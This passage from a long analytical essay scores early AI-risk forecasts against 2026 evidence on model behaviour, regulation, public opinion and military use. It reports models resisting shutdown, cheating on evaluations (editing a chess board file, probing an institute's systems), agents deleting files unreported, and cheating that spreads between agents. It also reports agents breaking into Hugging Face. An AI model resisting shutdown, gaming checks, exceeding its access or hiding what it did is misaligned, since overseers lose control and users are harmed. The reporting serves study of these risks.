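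Researchers at Google DeepMind raised a different objection to the shutdown experiment. They thought the models were confused about which instruction took priority, and when they stated clearly that shutdown did, the resistance they had seen disappeared. This weakens Omohundro's argument less than it seems to, because a model that disables a shutdown script to finish its problems is doing what he described. He didn't claim that an AI would value survival for its own sake. But if one clear sentence is often enough to stop this behaviour, the drive behind it is weak in present systems and easier to counteract than his readers tended to assume.

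There is much less evidence about resource acquisition, which is also on Omohundro's list. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes escape scenarios that test for survival-driven behaviour and runaway resource use, but no AI is known to have built up resources of its own on a large scale. Omohundro's claim is *mixed* so far. Self-preservation has appeared without anyone training for it, but whether it does depends on the wording of the prompt, which one wouldn't expect of a drive found in every design. He was writing about more advanced systems, so the verdict could change in either direction.

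### Cheating when nobody was looking for it

Evidence of AI misbehaviour is harder to call contrived when it comes from tests of something else. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can hack by asking them to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system, within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, used another AI to search the records of these tests for actions that broke the rules or went outside the task. All five models tried to cheat, though nobody had prompted them to. According to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, the lowest rate. The monitoring AI probably missed some cases, so the true rates may be higher.

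One of the tests was impossible because somebody had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

AISI's use of "cheating" doesn't imply an intention to deceive. When researchers asked the models about their actions, the models described them as wrong less than half the time, and some may have misunderstood the rules. In other cases, a model's written reasoning questioned whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took it anyway. Hibbard's reply to Yudkowsky didn't account for such cases, because he thought the whole problem was recognising the difference.

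Palisade had already run an experiment close to Omohundro's chess example. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that the researchers told models to win against Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and never won fairly. The older o1-preview tried to hack it in 36% of 123 runs. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because an unwinnable game encourages this kind of behaviour. Outside the laboratory, the most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which later led to lawsuits.

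This cheating fits poorly with one of Omohundro's predictions. He expected an advanced AI to guard against what he called counterfeit utility, a high score that doesn't reflect real success, because fooling its own scoring system wouldn't achieve its goal. Today's models often try to fool the scoring system. A defender could say that training has made the score itself their goal, so they are pursuing it as he predicted. But then his theory can't predict much until somebody works out what the goal is, and nobody can yet determine that by inspecting a trained network.

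### How much models differ

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the widest comparison so far, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios covered 11 environments, and the company ran each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one scenario, an agent asked to free some storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

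OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The four models that anyone can download cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. Small differences in this ranking mean little, since the 95% range for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between top and bottom is far too large to be chance. Rates also differ widely between models from the same company, such as Google's Neon and Flash. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5. AISI found no clear relation between cheating and capability, and concluded that training methods, including training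 aimed at good behaviour, strongly affect how much models cheat.

This counts against the early advocates if they meant that misbehaviour follows from intelligence alone. Yudkowsky called the failure of learned categories solvable but "unpatchable", yet developers seem to have patched much of it, at least in the situations that Gray Swan tests. Omohundro's qualification that the drives could be counteracted has held up better than his confidence that they would appear in every design.

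Low rates may not hold when agents interact, though. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also carried over to new problems. Of agents that had earlier seen one, 70% cheated on a fresh task with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

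None of the early writers covered here predicted that AIs would pick up bad habits from one another. Yudkowsky imagined one AI with one goal, and Hanson expected many AIs to keep each other in check through competition and contracts. Vaid's agents corrupted one another instead. Faisal also reports an Anthropic study, published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. That fits Yudkowsky's general picture, in which a flawed lesson affects behaviour far beyond the cases where it was learned.

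### Whether AI understands what people value

By 2023 language models could discuss ethics sensibly and usually did what their users meant. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI more optimistic. He distinguished between an AI understanding human values, giving people a function they could use to get an honest answer about how good any outcome was, and caring about those values itself. Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. But he argued that MIRI had thought it would be hard to get the function, as well as to make an AI care, and that GPT-4 nearly provided the function, with judgement close to an average person's.

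One of Barnett's examples came from a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, then MIRI's director. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps adding water until the room floods. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at that kind of task.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting something into an AI's preferences, which a good model of human ethics didn't do, and that complexity mattered because a complicated target is harder to put there. Another commenter compared asking GPT-4 what is good to phoning a stranger to ask, which also takes very little code and doesn't solve the problem. Others found the comparison unfair because a language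 model can be part of the AI that makes the decision, and because a stranger on the phone has none of the context.

The early texts support both sides. Yudkowsky wrote in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), which he later withdrew, that people use a great deal of mental complexity to judge what is friendly, and that if an AI could fully understand it, "there may be no need for design compromises." That treats understanding as most of the problem. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) is about how hard it is to state a wish completely. For example, someone who wishes only for their mother to be far from a burning building hasn't asked for her to arrive unhurt. Yudkowsky has since added a note denying that the essay argued that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. The denial is correct, but Barnett hadn't accused him of making that argument.

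*Magical Categories* supports Barnett most strongly. Yudkowsky wrote there that novices think the problem is to coerce an AI that has its own desires, whereas "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". He meant communicating the boundaries of categories like "good", which no training data could fully settle. But his 2006 message to Hibbard already contained MIRI's later reply. In it, he mocked the hope that a superintelligence would behave well because it would know "That's not what we really mean". He argued that an AI doesn't look over its own code and hand it back if the goal is wrong.

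MIRI is right that the distinction between knowing human values and caring about them was part of the argument from the start, but Barnett is also right that Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to convey those values to a machine. The claim that this would be a central difficulty scores *mixed*. Models trained on ordinary text learned human values well enough to apply them to most familiar cases. Yudkowsky was more worried about cases nobody has imagined yet, which a chatbot's good answers about familiar cases don't test.

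Yudkowsky's view did worst on timing. Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected such good language ability so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised someone's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Since 2020, machines have understood a great many sentences without gaining that control. Over-literal machines have also mostly failed to appear. In 2001 Yudkowsky mentioned a scenario that sceptics liked to raise, in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computers. AI has since helped to prove the hypothesis using ordinary data centres.

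Barnett later said that he had worded his point carelessly, and restated it as a claim that language models usually behave as a user intends. The cheating results are exceptions to this. They also make MIRI's distinction easier to take seriously than it was in 2023, because researchers have now found models that describe a rule correctly and then break it. One reader of Barnett's post wrote that current models do care about people's preferences in some sense, and that the important remaining question is whether they will do so robustly when they are much more powerful and under much more pressure.

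### Tools and agents

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested a way around the problem in a critique called *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He pointed out that software can work out the best action without taking it. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and displays the best one, then leaves the driver to decide. Deceiving the driver would serve no purpose. Karnofsky called such a system a tool and contrasted it with an agent, which makes the same calculation and then acts on the result. He thought an AGI could be a tool, and that the Institute had neglected this possibility. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that developers that reckless would be unlikely to apply the Institute's safety theory.

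Yudkowsky answered him that June, arguing that a driver can judge a route because the driver already knows what makes a route good. A superintelligence's plan for curing a disease might be far too complicated for anyone to check, he wrote, and an AI that summarises the plan must already know which of its consequences people would care about. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued on economic grounds that agents will be faster and cheaper than tools, which have to wait for a person at every step. Branwen also argued that agents will be more capable, because a system that can choose what to look up and what to try learns more than one that can't.

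ChatGPT was close to the tool Karnofsky described when it appeared in late 2022. It wrote text, and people decided what to do with it. He was right that very capable AI could take this form, which many people in 2012 doubted. But within about three years, developers were selling models that ran code, browsed the web and changed files without supervision, largely for the reasons Branwen gave. The suggestion that AI could remain a tool has *failed* as a guide to what companies would build, though nobody has shown that keeping it a tool was technically impossible.

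His reply about recklessness was half right. Companies did race to build agents, but OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leaders, also made the seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. Both companies use their own safety methods and very little of the Institute's theory.

The move to agents changed the kind of harm that AI does. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public user complaints about misbehaving agents. An AI sorted them into overlapping categories, and nobody has verified them. About 17% involve destructive actions and 7% involve unauthorised access. A system that only gives advice could do neither on its own. Most of the complaints describe little or no lasting damage, but 3.4% describe critical or irreversible harm. Many agents do ask for permission before they act, which preserves part of Karnofsky's idea.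 Ward observes that a person could switch off every safeguard in the cases he studied.

Yudkowsky's objection about checking would have applied even to a pure tool. AISI considers cheating especially dangerous in work where success is hard to verify, such as AI safety research. People who ask an AI for advice on that subject have to judge the answer themselves, whether or not the AI can act on it.

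## Claims about politics compared with laws, elections and polls

Hibbard thought the values of the most powerful AIs would come from whoever paid for them. A company would want profit, and a government would want military and political power. He concluded only a public movement, acting through elected governments, could make such organisations build AI that served everyone. Yudkowsky thought government rules would do more harm than good. There are now enough laws, polls and election results to test much of what they said.

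### The dispute in 2003

Yudkowsky had explained his objections to regulation two years earlier in *Creating Friendly AI*. He argued that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were also the people most likely to make an AI friendly, while a committee would only impose whatever guidelines its members found plausible. He wrote that every compulsory feature he had heard anyone propose was meant to be "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", as if an AI were a prisoner trying to escape. He expected Congress to favour rules of this kind, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and thought the result would be "completely unworkable".

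He also doubted that anyone could enforce a correct theory. A law could tell programmers to write modular code, he wrote, but a programmer who didn't understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. He didn't believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and that a court could also check objectively.

In May 2003 Hibbard replied that history showed the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development, and compared its rules to those that stop powerful companies from selling dangerous cars or polluting. Yudkowsky answered that there was nothing to fight over. Anyone who understood minds well enough to build a Friendly AI wouldn't use it for anything as "small and mean" as profit, and anyone else who tried would destroy the world by accident. He also wrote, in the message preserved on Hibbard's site, that there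 was "not a chance" of forcing an unwilling developer to build a Friendly AI.

Hibbard pointed out that government workers already checked the designs of nuclear reactors, and that Americans had used the political process to stop new ones from being built. He claimed that without a political movement unsafe AI was "a sure thing", but he didn't promise that regulation would make AI safe.

Later that month Hibbard predicted that many people would be frightened once machines began to surprise them with their intelligence, because science fiction had prepared them to fear AI, and that politicians would then act. He thought voters would no more accept unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power. He didn't expect serious pressure for regulation until machines began to surprise people, and thought that regulating the AI research of 2003 would be counterproductive.

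### The regulation Hibbard drafted

Yudkowsky challenged supporters of AI regulation to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that they believed would improve the chances of a good outcome. He said every supporter so far had failed. Three days later Hibbard offered a draft, while admitting he had no experience of regulation or law enforcement.

Under his rule, any machine that learned and could perform at least *N* mathematical operations per second would have to start with human happiness as its only value. Experts on human behaviour would teach software like that in his 2001 proposal to recognise happiness. He guessed that *N* should be about 10^15, which he hoped would exclude most harmless programs but cover anything much more intelligent than a person. Owners of large, harmless learning systems could apply for exemptions, and courts would settle disputes.

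Hibbard suggested two ways to enforce the limit. In the strict version, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could develop learning machines above it. In the milder one, the government would also license outside projects, put inspectors in their design teams and make the designers prove that they complied. Since there were few chip factories, the government could require powerful chips to detect when they were part of a large cluster and shut down unless they had an inspection certificate, or it could let only inspected computing centres buy the most powerful chips. Treaties and an international inspectorate would extend the system abroad. Hibbard also listed ways the plan could fail, including a scenario in which Saddam Hussein bought a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hired brilliant designers to build an unsafe AI in Kazakhstan.

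Yudkowsky objected that the required goal would itself be fatal, because an AI could satisfy it with vast numbers of tiny mannequins. He said that if he were in the business of passing regulations, he would ban Hibbard's design, and that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows". Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that people would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Institute.

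Hibbard's rule would have aged badly, though his ideas about enforcement have held up much better. A single Nvidia H100, a chip that data centres began using in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in AI training, which is the limit Hibbard set for a whole machine. He also considered restricting sales of individual chips above 10^12 operations per second, which would now cover ordinary smartphones. A regulator could have raised these numbers, but the happiness requirement would have made a method that Yudkowsky had good reason to distrust a legal requirement.

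### Giving up the research

Joy wanted to go further than Hibbard. In his *Wired* article he called on the world to give up the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, as the United States had given up biological weapons. He knew this would be harder to police, because these technologies had obvious commercial uses. Inspectors would need access to companies and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, and scientists would need the courage to report violations.

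Yudkowsky objected to Joy's use of "we", which assumed that humanity could act as one. He argued that even if most countries banned AI, computers would keep getting cheaper until a rogue state could build an AI, then a small faction, and finally a lone hacker. A ban, he thought, would give the lead to people who cared less about safety. He wanted to see the world give up nuclear weapons, as a test case, before he would believe that it could give up AI.

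Hibbard agreed in 2003 that nobody could stop people from building outlaw AIs. He also thought a ban was politically unlikely because AI would keep making people richer. In December 2005 he wrote that if the Institute's followers tried to stop others from building AI, they would very probably lose the political argument to voters who were benefiting from AI.

In a chapter on AI for a book about global catastrophic risks, Yudkowsky (2006) made his objection more general. He distinguished local strategies, which one determined group can carry out, from majoritarian ones, which need most people to cooperate, and unanimous ones, which a single defector can ruin. He wrote that halting a technology usually required unanimity and was therefore impossible. Majoritarian strategies, he argued, took decades, and he advised people not to start one unless willing to give it their whole lives. He considered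 raising a hundred million dollars vastly easier than changing global politics.

He allowed that legislation could help if one careless project couldn't cause a global catastrophe. A law might then require researchers to publish their plans for keeping AI friendly, or penalise them if their AIs did damage. He thought one careless project probably could cause such a catastrophe, but his description of legislation fits the later laws and lawsuits well.

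No government has given up AI, so Yudkowsky and Hibbard have so far been right that Joy's proposal wouldn't catch on. Whether it could have worked is *undecided*. But Yudkowsky's image of a hacker in a basement poorly describes who builds the most capable systems. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that the computing equipment in the largest data center draws 946 megawatts, which would be very hard to hide from an inspector.

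### Whether the public became alarmed

In 2001 Yudkowsky expected a "technophobic panic reaction" to be the most likely cause of public hostility to AI. In 2003 Hibbard expected surprising machines to frighten voters. He later added in *Open Source AI* that progress would be gradual up to human level, so people would have years to get used to household robots and machines they could talk to. He thought this everyday experience would start a real political debate.

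The forecasts of alarm are *borne out* in the United States. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026), 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) found more negative than positive views in all five surveys it compared. It also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Across 32 countries, Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

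More than a billion people use AI, so "panic" is too strong a word for the public's distrust of it. Hibbard assumed in 2005 that the benefits of AI would win voters over, but voters distrust it even though they use it.

The early advocates and critics were ahead of nearly everyone else on politics. In 2006, the Institute helped to organise a conference called the Singularity Summit. In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) complained that none of the speakers seemed likely to argue for government regulation, and asked why the organisers had not invited Hughes.

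### Jobs, bills and children

Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale. Most of the fears about AI that entered politics were of this kind rather than about losing control of it. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, but Transformer, a publication about AI policy, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups favouring safety did well.

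Voters made their clearest decisions on data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict construction. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents talked about utility bills, water and air pollution. Hibbard had imagined government inspectors visiting large computing centres, but he had not imagined local votes to block their construction.

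State governments have mostly sued over harm to users. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users. California's suit of 16 November alleges a harm closer to what the early advocates feared. The Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that the state argues the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

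In the Quinnipiac poll, many Americans also said they worry about extinction. But people can be "somewhat concerned" about many issues without voting on them, and candidates evidently expected to win more votes by talking about electricity bills.

Hibbard's forecast of what would alarm people is *mixed*. In 2003 he stressed fear of the machines' intelligence. In *Open Source AI* he wrote that machines able to do every job better than people would cause 100% unemployment, and that most people would object and seek legal limits on AI designs. The forecast in *Open Source AI* was closer to the campaigns of 2026, although unemployment is nowhere near 100%. Yudkowsky had said in 2003 that he might write off as "ordinary politics" disputes over programs that affected society but couldn't rapidly improve themselves. Most political disputes over AI so far have been about such programs.

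### De Garis's two parties

Hugo de Garis, who was directing a project to build an artificial brain at Xiamen University in China, made the most dramatic political forecast. *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis 1989) suggested that the main question in twenty-first-century politics was likely to be which species would dominate the planet. By 2008 he was more certain. *The Artilect War* divided people into Cosmists, who would want to build godlike machines; Terrans, who would want to stop them; and Cyborgs, who would want to become such machines themselves. De Garis predicted that robots would get noticeably smarter each year, political parties would form around the question, and people would begin to assassinate company bosses and sabotage factories. He expected a war between Cosmists and Terrans to kill billions late in the century.

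He offered two pieces of evidence. The first was a vote he usually held at his talks on whether humanity should build the machines despite the risk of extinction. The result was usually between an even split and 60 to 40 one way or the other, but people who come to a talk about godlike machines aren't a representative sample of the public. The second was a graph of deaths in major wars, which rose from 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. He extended the graph to billions by the end of the twenty-first century, but no war since 1945 has continued the trend.

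In Vice's interview *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, de Garis dismissed films in which people fight machines because he expected, correctly, that people would become alarmed before the machines got really smart. The even split he predicted hasn't appeared. Eight times as many Americans think AI is moving too fast as think it is moving too slowly, and majorities of both parties think it is moving too fast. Some people, usually called accelerationists, resemble his Cosmists, but they don't have a mass party.

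De Garis's forecast of violence is harder to dismiss. In the spring of 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In his April essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky condemned the attack and argued that violence couldn't achieve its purpose anyway, because other companies and researchers would carry on. He wrote that leaders who shared his fears were begging their followers to stay peaceful. De Garis predicted a campaign of assassination and sabotage, and one firebombing doesn't amount to a campaign. His prediction of a war late in the century is *undecided*.

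### Whether binding law followed

Alarm has produced some binding law, but much less than Hibbard expected. The European Union went furthest with its AI Act, which entered into force in 2024. The first rules, bans on a few uses, applied from February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that make general-purpose models have had to document them, and those with the largest models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. The rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due the same month, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and until as late as August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

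The EU AI Act doesn't quite follow Hibbard's sequence, in which machines surprise people, voters become frightened and politicians then act. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT's release, when most voters had given AI little thought. Lawmakers added most of the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, which fits his sequence better.

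In the United States, the states acted first. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broad safety bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who report dangers, which Joy had hoped scientists would do. Its definition of catastrophic risk explicitly includes a model that escapes its developer's control and causes mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

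Much of the argument among national politicians has been over whether states may pass such laws at all. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block state regulation of AI for ten years, and the Senate removed the measure by 99 to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for federal legislation to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. According to Transformer, the midterms made strong federal legislation much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

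Hibbard said that unregulated AI was as politically impossible as unregulated nuclear power. The United States put atomic energy under government control in 1946, before anyone had built a commercial nuclear power station, and a private company still needs a federal licence to run a reactor. An American company can train the most powerful AI without federal permission, so Hibbard's comparison has *failed* so far as a claim about his own country. It can also be read as a broader claim that democracies would end up regulating AI, which is *borne out* in Europe and in a few American states, and Congress may yet regulate it too.

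### The challenge and the laws that now exist

Yudkowsky asked for a rule that was specific, enforceable and likely to improve the chances of a good outcome. SB 53 is specific, and a court can check whether a company has published a plan or reported an incident. The AI Act also uses a numerical threshold, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Both laws base their thresholds on computing power, as Hibbard's draft did, but they count the total used in training instead of the speed of the machine.

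Yudkowsky expected lawmakers to choose unbreakable commands for AI, but neither law orders an AI to obey any. Both mostly require companies to describe their own precautions and report what goes wrong, which is close to the legislation he imagined in 2006. The closest match to Hibbard's rule about values is China's requirement, since 2023, that public generative AI services uphold "core socialist values", though this is probably not the democratic control Hibbard had in mind.

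Whether the laws make AI safer is *undecided*. SB 53 has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion, so the company earns $1 million in under eleven minutes. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company of that size. Neither law prevented the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for six months and the European Commission couldn't yet fine anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

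Yudkowsky's forecast that Congress would pass an unworkable law can't be scored until Congress passes a law on AI. His guess about the kind of rules lawmakers would write was wrong. But his stronger claim, that no law could both be checkable in court and guarantee a safe AI, has held so far. Regulators can confirm that a company followed its safety plan, but nobody yet knows how to check whether the plan is good enough.

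### How Yudkowsky came to want a treaty

Yudkowsky later gave up his opposition to government action. In the TIME article *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough*, also circulated as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. He proposed shutting down the large computing clusters and capping the computing power anyone could use to train an AI.

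In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he described a draft treaty from his organisation. Governments would gather the specialised chips used for advanced AI into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. If a country built a secret data centre and diplomacy failed, the others should be willing to destroy it with conventional weapons. In 2001 he had said the researchers at the most advanced projects were the best available safeguard. Now he wrote that the founders of AI companies "have been selected to be blind to difficulties".

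Much of Yudkowsky's plan is close to what Hibbard sent him in May 2003, with powerful chips confined to inspected centres and an international body to check on them. But Hibbard hoped to get a safe superintelligence built under democratic control, while Yudkowsky now wants to stop anyone from building one. To enforce a ban, a government can limit computing power by counting chips, without knowing how to recognise a Friendly AI. This avoids the problem that Yudkowsky thought made regulation useless.

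He also changed his mind about politicians and the precedent set by nuclear weapons. In 2001 he used nuclear weapons to argue that the world couldn't give anything up, but by 2026 he was citing the treaties that slowed their spread as proof that countries could cooperate without a global tyranny. He told supporters of a proposed national ban on new data centres that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from another country. The supporters then added a restriction on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. He wrote that politicians had turned out to be "a lot more sensible, in some real-life cases" than libertarian writing had led him to believe.

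Hibbard saw before Yudkowsky did that AI safety would need law, and Yudkowsky's later position counts against his earlier one. That doesn't prove that law will work. Yudkowsky wants the ceiling on computing power to fall over time because a fixed ceiling would weaken as algorithms improved. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that continues, the ceiling would have to drop to an eighth of its starting level within two years just to hold AI where it was. Governments would have to agree to each reduction while voters were getting used to what the previous generation of models could do for them, and Hibbard had warned in 2005 that opponents of AI would lose that argument.

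## Claims about militaries compared with the conduct of states

Yudkowsky's treaty would need militaries as well as companies to accept a limit on computing power. In the 2000s, it wasn't obvious that militaries would notice AI in time to want it. In 2006, Hibbard described the Singularity Institute's plan as one in which a friendly AI would take over the world before governments had time to react. He thought this very unlikely and expected governments to want AI for themselves. By February 2026, the Pentagon was using an American company's model to plan operations and threatening to force the company to remove the model's safeguards.

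### Robots that choose their targets

Armies wanted machines that could fight without people well before they were ready. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention in their survey that in 2000 Congress told the US armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The armed forces missed both targets.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, gave the best-known early warning about autonomous weapons. He was worried because he doubted that machines would become intelligent. In a 2007 Guardian article, he objected to letting robots decide whom to kill when they had no reliable way to tell a soldier from a civilian. He wanted international rules, and in 2009 he helped found a committee of academics to campaign for them. He also warned that people could build cheap copies of these weapons from ordinary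 parts, and that terrorists eventually would.

Sharkey's second warning has come true. Islamic State was dropping explosives from hobby drones in Iraq within ten years, and cheap drones have since transformed the war in Ukraine. People still steer most of these drones or choose their targets, though some can finish an attack on their own. Sharkey's forecast is *mixed* so far, because the weapons have spread faster than armies have handed over the decision to kill to machines.

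In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and other vehicles within two years.

The early advocates paid much less attention to this kind of weapon. Carl Shulman, who then worked at the Institute, and Stuart Armstrong thought drones would not greatly change the balance between leading militaries, because a country that was slightly behind could still rely on older weapons, including nuclear ones. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) were more worried about an AI that could invent new weapons faster than any rival. Nuclear deterrence has survived the spread of drones, but little in their argument suggested how much cheap drones would matter in a war like Ukraine's.

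### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Hibbard's claim that governments would give AIs their own values, meaning political and military power, got its clearest test in a contract dispute.

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the military used Claude for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon.) The contracts excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. Amodei considered the surveillance incompatible with democracy. He objected to the weapons mainly because he thought AI wasn't yet reliable enough, and he allowed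 that they might one day prove critical to national defence.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology from a later court opinion. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept. According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to force it to remove the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second implied it was essential.

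Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. According to Constantin (2026), *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, the Pentagon's technology chief was saying by September that 90% of its classified AI work had moved elsewhere.

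Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the possibility that an over-constrained AI might shut down during a military operation.

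The Pentagon had in mind a case in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company still shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

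Hibbard's claim is *mixed*. He was right that a government would fight over what an AI would and wouldn't do, but so far he has been wrong about how. He pictured governments building AIs and training them to value power. The Pentagon instead bought models that companies had trained, and objected when the models or their makers refused something.

Hibbard trusted elected governments to restrain selfish companies, but in this dispute a company wanted limits that an elected government wanted to remove. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. That is close to what Hibbard told Yudkowsky in 2003 about trusting elected representatives, though he also assumed they would be more cautious than companies.

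### What OpenAI agreed to

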